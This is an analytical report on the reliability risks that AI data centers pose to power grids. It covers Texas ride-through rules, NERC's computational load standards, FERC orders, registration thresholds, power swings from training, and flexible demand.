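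Others disputed ERCOT's authority to make the rule. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large power users, argued that ERCOT cannot legally impose standards on retail customers, and wanted to replace "requirements" with "guidance". The Texas Blockchain Council raised the same objection and, like the power companies Vistra and Intersect, also argued that the rule was unlawfully retroactive. ERCOT rejected both arguments in its *NOGRR Comments* of April 2026. A member of the commission's staff wrote that the reliability concerns were beyond debate and grew with each new large computational load (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

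The rule still does not cover steel mills, oil and gas sites and other large users, even though the largest industrial load loss in Texas was 818 MW. ERCOT said in its *NOGRR Comments* of March 11, 2026, that it excluded them because they do not currently pose as large a risk as the expected growth in data centers and mines. It intends to write separate requirements for traditional industries.

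## NERC and FERC: from voluntary alerts to mandatory standards

No federal reliability standard applied to data centers when Northern Virginia lost 1,500 MW of load in July 2024 or when it lost 3,800 MW two years later. NERC's standards bind only the companies on its registry, such as those that own transmission lines, run power stations, plan the network or balance supply and demand. A data center is a utility's customer and fits none of these categories. NERC could investigate the load losses, but it could not fine data center owners for disconnecting or make them disclose their settings.

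### What the alerts required

NERC began by sending alerts to companies already under its authority. Its alerts have three levels. Level 1 alerts only provide information, Level 2 alerts recommend actions, and Level 3 alerts list actions that NERC considers essential. NERC's board must approve Level 3 alerts. Recipients must respond to Level 2 and Level 3 alerts.

A Level 2 alert on large loads went out in September 2025, with responses due in early January 2026. The responses showed that most companies were poorly prepared, and on May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for grid planners, operators and transmission owners:

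| Subject | What NERC asked for |
|---|---|
| Modeling | Collect each site's UPS settings, reconnection times, ramp rates and intended use, and model it with PERC1 or better |
| Studies | Find how much load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make computational load drop |
| Changes | Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or converts to another use |
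| Commissioning | Test new sites with their computing equipment installed and running |
| Protection | Check how each site's protection responds to normally cleared faults, and correct problems on the utility's side |
| Recording | Install fault recorders, or get access to the customer's |
| Communication | Set up direct contact with sites and send them instructions to prevent emergencies |

Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. But NERC wrote that the alert "does not create a mandatory obligation to take the Essential Actions" and that companies would face no penalty for not taking any of the seven. On the reporting form, a utility could answer that it would change its practices "beyond 2028" or, if it explained why, that it had no plans to change them.

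NERC later made this point less clear. In July, its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) described the seven actions as ones companies "must implement".

In the alert, NERC also asked for less on load loss than it may seem from the table. Under the protection item, planners should make sure that normally cleared faults do not cut off computational load, but this excludes load that customers' own equipment disconnects, as happened in Virginia. NERC asked planners to include such losses in their studies and transmission owners to work with customers on ride-through "where possible".

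Data center owners did not have to respond because they were not on the registry. NERC addressed them, along with equipment manufacturers, in a nonbinding guideline published around the same time.

### FERC's two orders

FERC acted twice in the summer of 2026, using different powers. Section 206 of the Federal Power Act lets it replace unreasonable rates and terms for transmission service. On June 18, it used this power to issue PJM and its transmission owners the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), one of six such orders to grid operators. FERC found that PJM's tariff, which sets its rates and terms, appeared unjust and unreasonable because it lacked adequate provisions for large loads. PJM had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how it would change it.

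The order covers new customers that connect above 69 kV and have a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. FERC is dealing separately with data centers that share a connection with a power station. Most of the order is about how large loads apply for service, how PJM studies them and who pays for new lines. But FERC also asked about "ongoing operational requirements", and PJM included its ride-through rule in its response.

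Five grid operators filed tariff changes in November, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and generators together in a single year-long review. According to Howland, other operators focused on flexible loads, on customers who bring their own generating capacity, and on cost transparency.

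On July 16, FERC acted under section 215, which covers reliability standards. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to propose one and then approve the proposal or send it back. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) requires NERC to submit the first standards on computational loads and the criteria for who must register by December 31, 2026. NERC must also submit a plan for a second phase by March 1, 2027.

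NERC had told FERC in March that it intended to file by the end of the year. FERC turned this into an obligation because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". But the order is addressed to NERC, and according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's briefing *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), it places no immediate requirements on data centers.

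### Who would have to register

NERC's first proposal, in April 2026, would have created a single category called the Computational Load Entity. In August, NERC (2026) replaced it with two, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator, and raised the thresholds:

| | April proposal | August proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Total load | At least 20 MW | At least 50 MW |
| Connection voltage | At least 60 kV | At least 100 kV |
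| Connection | A single point | One or more points |
| Computing at the site | At least 1 MW | The site's primary use |

The April thresholds resembled those for solar and wind farms, whose owners must register at 20 MVA and 60 kV. NERC received comments from 43 organizations, including data center companies. They supported addressing the risk but argued that the threshold was too low or that NERC had not justified it technically.

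The 1 MW test would have covered even a factory with a total load of 20 MW if it had a 1 MW server room. NYSRC's *LLWG Meeting Minutes 4* (2026), from a working group of New York's reliability council, record that Ross Altman of the state's grid operator thought this level would create an administrative burden. The group decided not to recommend filing comments because it considered the issue more an administrative concern than a reliability one.

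NERC defended the 50 MW threshold by estimating how much load it would cover. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a summary by an employee of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, reports that NERC counts 41,827 MW of active data center load and expects another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027. By NERC's estimate, a 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of the total, and a 75 MW threshold, the size at which ERCOT's rules for large users begin, would cover 80%.

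The difference is 4,268 MW, more than Virginia lost in July 2026. Even with the lower threshold, about 11,300 MW would remain outside the standards. The remaining gap matters little if the smaller sites are scattered, but several 40 MW data centers near the same transmission line could disconnect together, just as a single large one could. The August wording helps with large campuses because it adds up all of a site's connections, but it does not include neighboring sites with different owners in that total.

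Some commenters wanted NERC to select sites by how their load behaves instead of by industry. The 818 MW loss at an industrial site in Texas supports their view, because that site would be exempt at any threshold. But a test based on behavior would be hard to apply, because NERC would need to know how a site responds to faults before it could require the owner to provide data on that response.

### What the first standards require

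The first phase consists of three new standards and changes to two existing ones. NERC (2026) lists the new ones as CLO-001, CLO-002 and CLO-003:

- CLO-001 covers connection studies and the data that planners need to model a site.
- CLO-002 covers operating data and communication with grid operators. NERC's plans for the first phase include a duty to respond to operators' emergency instructions.
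- CLO-003 covers the coordination of protection settings and the recording of disturbances.

NERC could draft the new standards quickly because it took much of the language from standards that already bind utilities and generators. It also removed computational load sites from the two older standards on connecting new facilities, so that a single lapse by an owner would not violate two standards.

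CLO-003 is the most relevant to the load losses in Virginia, because coordination could reveal a mismatch between dip counters and reclosing sequences before a fault occurs. But the first phase does not require data centers to stay connected during a fault (ride-through). NERC left that to the second phase, along with model validation, electromagnetic modeling and cybersecurity.

*NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* (Meier, 2026) describes a strategy of starting with rules about process and leaving out technical details that are still evolving. There is a good case for this, because planners lack validated models of data centers and numerical limits written now could turn out to be wrong. FERC likewise asked for measures that reduce the risk soon but can be refined later.

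Data centers are connecting faster than NERC can write standards. NERC forecasts that data center load will grow by 90% between the August count and the end of 2027, and it will still be drafting the second phase for much of that time. Owners will choose the equipment for many of these sites before they know what a national ride-through standard will require. If that standard exempts existing sites, as the Texas rule does, planners will have better data about those sites, but no federal rule will require owners to improve them. Henry reports that a NERC working group is already drafting the formal request for a standard on how computational loads perform during disturbances.

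NERC has moved faster than it planned. In July, it expected a 45-day comment period in August, another in the fourth quarter and board adoption in December. The August comment period lasted only 30 days, and the standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They then needed approval from NERC's board and from FERC. On December 2, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (POWER Magazine, 2026) reported that both organizations were moving ahead with their requirements.

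Brinckman estimates that FERC will approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027. Each standard has its own implementation plan, so approval will not make every requirement enforceable at once.

### How solar and wind farms came under the standards

Rules for solar and wind farms developed in a similar way. In August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and inverters disconnected about 1,200 MW of solar generation even though the lines' protection had worked correctly. NERC responded with alerts and guidelines, but similar losses continued. In 2023, FERC issued Order No. 901, which required NERC to write mandatory standards for inverters.

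FERC ordered mandatory standards for inverters seven years after the first large event, compared with two years for data centers. It gave NERC about a year to file the first inverter standards and three years to file the last, due on November 4, 2026. For computational loads, it allowed five and a half months for the first phase.

For inverters, NERC wrote the ride-through standard in the first round and filed standards on modeling and operating data a year later, the reverse of its order for data centers. The later group, described in the Federal Register (2026), includes revised versions of some of the standards that NERC used as templates for data centers. NERC is already revising the inverter ride-through standard, and Texas RE mentions a guide to enforcement discretion for it. This suggests that setting technical limits early is risky, and it supports NERC's decision to start with data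 this time. However, inverter owners have had a ride-through standard to design for while NERC corrects it.

Inverters and data centers pose a similar technical problem. In both cases, control settings made many separate units disconnect during faults that the grid handled normally, and planners' models did not predict it. But a solar farm stops earning money when it disconnects, while a data center loses almost nothing by switching to batteries, so data center owners have less reason to fix the problem voluntarily.

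The inverter standards also suggest how much work the first phase would take. PolicyRisk summarizes FERC's estimate for one of the data-sharing standards that CLO-002 borrows from. Newly registered owners and operators of smaller inverter plants would each spend eight hours a year on it, or 6,408 hours in total across 801 respondents. This part would probably take a data center owner little time too. Ride-through could be much more expensive, because some sites would need new equipment.

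*NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes a "substantial" risk of FERC enforcement. Penalties for violating a reliability standard can exceed $1 million per day.

### Federal or state authority

States regulate retail electricity sales and local distribution, and a data center is normally a retail customer. NERC's power to regulate it depends on section 215, which gives FERC authority over the "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system. A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts from a 230 kV line is a user in the ordinary sense, and NERC has asked FERC to recognize its authority on this basis.

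An opponent could reply that the same section excludes local distribution facilities from the bulk power system, and that Congress did not mean to regulate what happens behind a retail customer's meter. Large power users in Texas made a similar argument against ERCOT's ride-through rule. FERC's July order does not discuss this objection. It directs NERC to write the criteria "necessary for the registration of computational load entities", which assumes NERC may register them. Nelson Mullins (2026), another law firm, writes that FERC has "opened the door" to direct obligations for some data centers.

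Raising the voltage threshold from 60 to 100 kV strengthens NERC's legal position, since 100 kV is also the usual lower limit for the transmission equipment its standards cover. The wording could still be disputed because it applies to a site "supplied through electrical equipment" connected at 100 kV or more, which could include a data center that takes power at a lower voltage from a utility's substation.

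The June orders largely avoid this problem. They concern the terms on which utilities and other eligible customers take transmission service on behalf of large loads, and a utility can pass those conditions on to a data center through its contract. But this approach works only where one of the six grid operators runs the network. That excludes most of the Southeast, where utilities run their own grids, and most of Texas, where FERC does not regulate transmission rates. Section 215 applies in both regions, so a NERC standard could set the same minimum requirements for data centers in Georgia, Texas and Virginia.

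Even with federal standards in place, Section 215 would let states take their own measures to keep electric service reliable, as long as these do not conflict with a NERC standard. Texas could therefore keep a stricter ride-through rule than the one NERC eventually writes.

### When several companies control one site

Registration is simple if one company owns the building and runs the servers. In a shared data center, the landlord may own the switchgear and generators while tenants own the racks and sometimes the UPS. A tenant may therefore control the settings that disconnect the site from the grid, and it also decides when a training job starts and stops.

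The April proposal covered any company that "is the end user or hosts end users", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), so a landlord and its tenant could both have had to register for the same building. The August version assigns duties to the company that "owns and maintains" the site and the one that operates it. Since NERC defines a site by its buildings and installations, the landlord would probably register as the owner. It is less clear whether a tenant that runs only its own racks counts as an operator. If it doesn't, the landlord would have to use the lease to get data from the tenant, and could be penalized if the tenant refused.

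The utility controls the rest, because it decides how often and how quickly a line recloses. A duty to coordinate therefore helps only if it also requires the utility to disclose its reclosing sequence.

The standards will also define a "qualified change", a later change that the companies must report and that triggers new modeling and studies. Uptime Intelligence (2026), a research group that covers data centers, urged NERC to judge changes where the facility connects to the grid, because the electrical equipment there has well-defined characteristics. The alternative is to examine the computing equipment as well, including its firmware and software.

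The choice is difficult for AI training sites like the one Dominion monitored, where the power swings kept changing frequency. If NERC counted every change in how such a site schedules its work, owners might have to request a new study every few weeks. If it counted only changes to electrical equipment, a site's swings could move to a frequency at which the grid resonates, and no one would have to tell the utility.

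## Whether compute growth ties AI development to grid reliability

If rescheduling a training job can require a new grid study, AI developers and grid operators depend on each other's decisions. The broader claim is that choices about chips, training software and site design now affect grid stability, and that stability limits affect where, when and how companies train models. This is a separate issue from whether there is enough electricity for AI. A region with ample power stations can still become unstable if its data centers all disconnect at once, and a shortage of power stations would limit AI development even if every data center stayed connected through every grid fault.

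### From computing to the grid

Growth in computing could endanger stability through larger single sites, through clustering, and through shared designs or training jobs that make many megawatts act together. Some of these effects have happened, while others are projections:

| Channel | Measured | Projected or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Larger single sites | 818 MW lost at one industrial site in Texas | A data center of 2,000 to 4,000 MW disconnects |
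| Clustering | About 3,800 MW lost in Northern Virginia after one line failed | 5,957 MW lost in North Texas after one fault |
| Shared designs | Most of the load lost in July 2024 dropped at the third voltage dip | Similar losses wherever developers reuse the designs |
| One training job | A swing of 10 to 15 MW at a Virginia site | Swings large enough to disturb a whole interconnection |

The largest connection request ERCOT was tracking in 2022 was for 1,000 MW, but by November 2024 it was regularly receiving requests for 2,000 to 4,000 MW. A single failure could cut off an entire site of that size, so ERCOT adopted its 1,000 MW connection rule for newer projects. ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2025) extends the rule to older projects if their owners add 75 MW or more. But none of the recorded data center losses above 1,000 MW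 came from a single site, so the danger from giant sites is still a projection.

The evidence on clustering is stronger, given the losses in Northern Virginia. Texas has the same pattern on a smaller scale. ERCOT (2025) found that four cryptocurrency mines in Central Texas, with 890 MW of approved demand, accounted for eight of 24 load losses in areas with concentrated electronic loads. Clustering in Texas will probably increase. In *Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades in terms of Loss of Load Reduction*, Kang (2025) studied a grid for 2030 or 2031 in which 11.3 of 15.2 GW of large electronic loads are in West Texas and the Panhandle.

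In a cluster, even a site that rides through voltage dips can add to a sudden loss of load, because a fault may disconnect the line that supplies it. Cheng proposes subtracting such a site's demand from the 3,200 MW that its neighbors are allowed to put at risk, provided the site is smaller than 1,000 MW. A site drawing 800 MW would leave its neighbors with 2,400 MW.

Size, clustering and shared designs would matter for any fast-growing kind of data center, but only AI training lets software decisions directly affect the grid. Rescheduling probably explains why the frequency of the power swings at the Virginia site changed. The swings caused no reported damage.

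### From the grid to AI

The effects of stability limits on AI are easier to see in connection rules and equipment than in canceled projects. Since February 2026, every planned large load in Texas has had to go through a quarterly stability assessment before it first draws power. To connect a load in the last quarter of 2026, the utility had to meet the prerequisites by May 1. If the assessment shows that the new load could push a potential loss above 3,200 MW, ERCOT will let it connect only with an operating limit.

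This could soon affect real projects. Cheng's study covered eight planned loads, totaling about 3.9 GW, that were due to connect before July 2026. Four groups of sites could exceed the threshold. None of the sites in these groups met the new ride-through requirements, and ERCOT said it would prepare a monitoring and mitigation plan for each group. But no group had reached the threshold by June, and ERCOT did not name any project it had refused or delayed.

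Jensen and colleagues write that "new datacenter projects have been denied" because training can cause instability. They cite only a trade report about the rejection of a 100 MW gas-powered campus in North Carolina. The report's headline does not mention stability, so this is weak evidence for a general claim.

Other obstacles are much better documented. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labor and equipment, and local opposition. Idaho National Laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026) adds that developers build faster than utilities can upgrade the grid or buy large transformers. The Texas governor's pause on new connections applies to data centers regardless of how well they ride through faults, so it does not show that stability held back any particular project.

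Some developers are also redesigning their data centers, according to Latitude Media's *As more data center trip off the grid ride-through rules gain steam*. The AI infrastructure company Crusoe will install 5 GW of uninterruptible power supplies from ON.energy, which connect at medium voltage and are meant to handle grid faults and the power swings of AI work. ON.energy says some of its customers, including an unnamed one in Texas, have been able to connect sooner. Another developer, Verrus, is building ride-through into all its data centers. In a simulation run by a national laboratory, it tested a model of a 70 MW site against an event like the July 2024 load loss in Virginia.

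Limits on power swings affect how companies train. Besides Southern Company's limits and ERCOT's proposal, ESIG's *Large Loads Requirement Philosophy* (2025) describes a rule from ATC, the Midwestern transmission company. Loads above 200 MW must vary by less than 25 MW over any five seconds, unless a study justifies an exception. In the square-wave model, a company running a job on 100,000 H100s would have to cut the swing from 67 MW to below 25 MW. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) also includes a ramp limit for California. Companies are already adapting their hardware and software to reduce such swings, as Nvidia has with rack capacitors and Meta has with filler computation.

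The published accounts of load losses do not report any interrupted training runs, but some may have occurred, since owners rarely disclose what their servers were doing.

### What steel mills and smelters already do

Heavy industry has long put difficult loads on the grid. The arc in an electric steel furnace constantly lengthens, breaks and restarts, so the furnace's demand can jump by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second. Utilities and mill owners use fast reactive-power equipment to limit the resulting voltage flicker. An aluminum smelter can draw hundreds of megawatts day and night, and the grid loses that demand at once if its rectifiers trip.

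A sceptic can also point out that no one has attributed a blackout to data centers, even after the loss of 3,800 MW. Some of the starkest warnings come from companies that sell remedies. In Webb's article, ON.energy's chief technology officer says that losing 2.6 GW in West Texas could take down the whole region. ERCOT used 2.6 GW as its planning limit in 2025, but its later studies raised the limit to 3.2 GW.

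Simulations give the sceptic some support. ERCOT's *Evaluation of Voltage Ride Through Requirement* (2025) simulated large electronic loads during critical faults, including more than 30 representative events. All the loads with ride-through capability similar to what the new Texas rule requires stayed connected. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 1,000 MW data center on progressively weaker grids. As the short-circuit capacity fell from 6,000 to 2,000 megavolt-amperes, the damping ratio of the main voltage oscillation fell from 22.7% to 15%, but the oscillation still died away. On the weakest grids, the site broke other operating limits before this oscillation became unstable.

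These results show that a large data center with suitable equipment and a strong enough grid connection need not be dangerous. But they do not show that existing sites are safe, and data centers differ from older industries in several ways.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) notes that utilities have never before seen single loads as large as the new data centers, some of which exceed a gigawatt. Dozens of data centers can also respond to the same voltage dip within milliseconds, whereas the fluctuations from steel mills partly cancel because the mills do not melt scrap on a common schedule.

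An arc furnace's power draw can fluctuate faster than a training step, but its variation is spread over many frequencies. Training is unusual because its power swings repeat regularly, which lets a resonance build up.

Smelter owners also want their plants to stay connected as much as the grid operator does, because the metal can freeze in the pots if a smelter loses power for several hours. Owners of data centers with backup power have less reason to stay connected.

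The pace of building leaves less time to correct mistakes. According to Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2025), the large-load growth that ERCOT was studying rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in 11 months. Developers will not build all of it, but planners have to study it with unvalidated models. Engineers know many of the remedies, as the sceptic says, but it is difficult to apply them at enough sites before a large loss happens under worse conditions than those of July 2026.

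### Can AI data centers help the grid?

Operators could use the same control over computing that causes power swings to adjust demand when the grid needs it. Emerald AI makes software that does this and has formed the AI Energy Management Alliance with Google and Nvidia to promote flexible data centers. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes an early field demonstration of the software in Phoenix. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a 25% reduction in demand for three hours that preserved quality of service.

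A later trial in London was more demanding. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran 96 Nvidia accelerators for five days on a mix of fine-tuning, training and batch inference. The cluster drew about 130 kW. Britain's National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests to change its power, some without warning, and the control software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. The cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets in these requests:

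| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Emergency based on a 2019 lightning strike | About 30% less power within 40 seconds |
| Further emergency tests | 40% less within about a minute |
| Long reductions | 10% to 40% less for two to ten hours |

High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed less urgent ones. In a separate test during a winter peak in Virginia, operators moved 10% of a cluster's live inference traffic to Illinois.

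These are real measurements, but a 1,000 MW site is about 7,700 times as large as the London cluster. The team includes employees of Emerald AI and Nvidia, which benefit if flexible sites can connect sooner. The mix of jobs also made the task easier than it would be at a site that runs one large training job, because such a site has no lower-priority jobs to delay.

A response within 40 seconds can help during a shortage of generation, but it comes too late to prevent a voltage-triggered load loss. It could also conflict with limits on power swings. If a 1,000 MW site cut its demand by 30% at a steady rate over 40 seconds, its power would change by 37.5 MW every five seconds, more than ATC's general limit allows. Utilities would have to exempt changes they request.

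Data centers running inference can help keep local voltage within limits. *OpenG2G* (Chung, Liang et al., 2026) simulated data centers that change how many requests each server processes together. They use smaller batches to reduce power when voltage is low and larger batches to raise it when voltage is high. All three control methods tested reduced voltage violations, but stronger voltage control tended to mean fewer answers per second. The simulations covered local distribution networks with adjustments once a second, so the results do not apply to transmission faults that last a twentieth of a second.

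### Starting a training job to steady generators

Kim (2026), in *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support*, proposes using a sudden rise in training demand as a brake. When a fault disconnects one of the lines out of a region, its power stations may no longer be able to export all their output. Their rotors speed up and can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. For a single generator,

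(2H/ω) × d²δ/dt² = P_m − P_e,

where δ is the rotor's angle relative to the rest of the grid, H its inertia constant, ω the grid's angular frequency, P_m the mechanical power from the turbine and P_e the electrical power the generator delivers. P_e includes exports and local demand. If a nearby data center starts a waiting training job, local demand rises and the rotor accelerates less.

In Kim's simplest simulation, a generator could safely produce 665 MW without any added data center demand. Adding 66 MW of demand, starting 0.05 seconds after the fault cleared, raised the limit to 715 MW. With another 0.1 seconds of delay, the same improvement required 87 MW, and with another half second it required 433 MW.

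Raising data center demand after a fault could plausibly help South Korea, where a stability limit holds power stations on the east coast to about 11.5 GW of their 19.2 GW capacity. Kim treated existing loads of 653 MW in the region as AI data centers and found that the extra demand increased the limit. The increase was generally larger when the data centers were electrically closer to the generators.

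Nobody has demonstrated such a response at a scale of several megawatts. Kim estimates a total delay of 0.16 seconds by adding up the delays of the individual components. The site would also need spare computing capacity. In the square-wave model, about 99,000 H100s would have to go from idle to full power to raise demand by 66 MW. Kim suggests drawing on the unused power capacity of inference clusters, which would avoid keeping so many chips idle just for this purpose.

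A data center would also have to ride through severe faults reliably before it could offer this service. In the simplest simulation, the fault is at the same point on the grid as the data center, so the site's voltage would collapse for a tenth of a second. A typical site would switch to its batteries just when the generator needed more load, and the rotor would speed up even more.

### What on-site generation changes

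A data center with its own power station relies less on the region's supply, but it can still disturb the grid if it stays connected. Suppose a site generates the 500 MW it uses. If a voltage dip makes the servers switch to batteries while the generator keeps running, 500 MW suddenly flows out to the grid, the same surplus as if the site had no generator. If the generator trips and the servers stay on, the grid has to supply 500 MW at once. The disturbance is small only if both stay connected or both disconnect together. ERCOT also applies its 1,000 MW connection rule to sites that share a connection with a generator.

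Disconnecting from the grid entirely would protect other customers but leave the owner with a much smaller system to keep stable. If its turbines stored 4 GW-s of energy, a 67 MW swing would initially change the frequency by 0.5 Hz per second, compared with 0.01 Hz per second on a Texas grid with 201 GW-s. The generator shafts would also be very close to the load, which could make torsional resonance more likely.

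Developers are aware of the stability problem. Electrical Contractor's *It's Not Just the Load* reports that ABB is working with VoltaGrid, a builder of local power systems, to provide several US projects with synchronous condensers that have flywheels for extra inertia. On-site generation thus moves some of the work of stabilizing a grid from the utility to the data center's supplier.

According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* (2026), PJM wants large new customers to secure new generating capacity or risk having their power reduced during shortages. That capacity can be far from the data center. It would help meet peak demand, but it would not stop the data center from disconnecting during a fault.

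### Who pays and who has a reason to act

Data center owners choose the settings that cause a load loss, while the grid operator and other customers bear most of the risk. Owners therefore have little reason to pay for ride-through without a rule, a contract or the prospect of a faster connection.

A rough estimate suggests that a faster grid connection could be a strong incentive to buy storage. At $3.7 million for a rack of 72 accelerators, the 83,000 accelerators at Meta's 150 MW site would cost about $4.3 billion. Storage at EasyRider's material cost of $0.35 per watt would add about $53 million, or 1.2%. If accelerators last five years, leaving them unused for a month wastes about $71 million of their value. An owner whose chips are already waiting would save money by buying the storage if it brought the connection forward by a month. The estimate leaves out installation costs, and smoothing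 equipment alone may not satisfy a ride-through rule.

The incentive is weaker for existing sites, especially where they are exempt from the rules. In Texas, a group of neighboring sites that exceeded the 3,200 MW limit might face restrictions, and each owner would prefer that another paid for the upgrade. ERCOT could reduce this problem by curtailing sites that lack ride-through capability before others, so that owners who had invested in better equipment would keep the benefit.

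Similarly, in a shared data center, a tenant that controls the training software has little reason to slow its job so that the landlord can meet a limit on power swings, unless the lease assigns the cost of smoothing them.

If a cluster of data centers needs the utility to install a new synchronous condenser, the utility can charge those data centers or spread the cost among all its customers. In its proposed purchase of backup generating capacity, PJM would divide the cost among zones according to their expected load growth, and states would decide how much each retail customer pays. That plan addresses supply shortages, but state regulators would face a similar choice over stability equipment. Charging data centers directly would encourage them to install their own stabilizing equipment, though one shared device on the grid might cost less than equipping every site.
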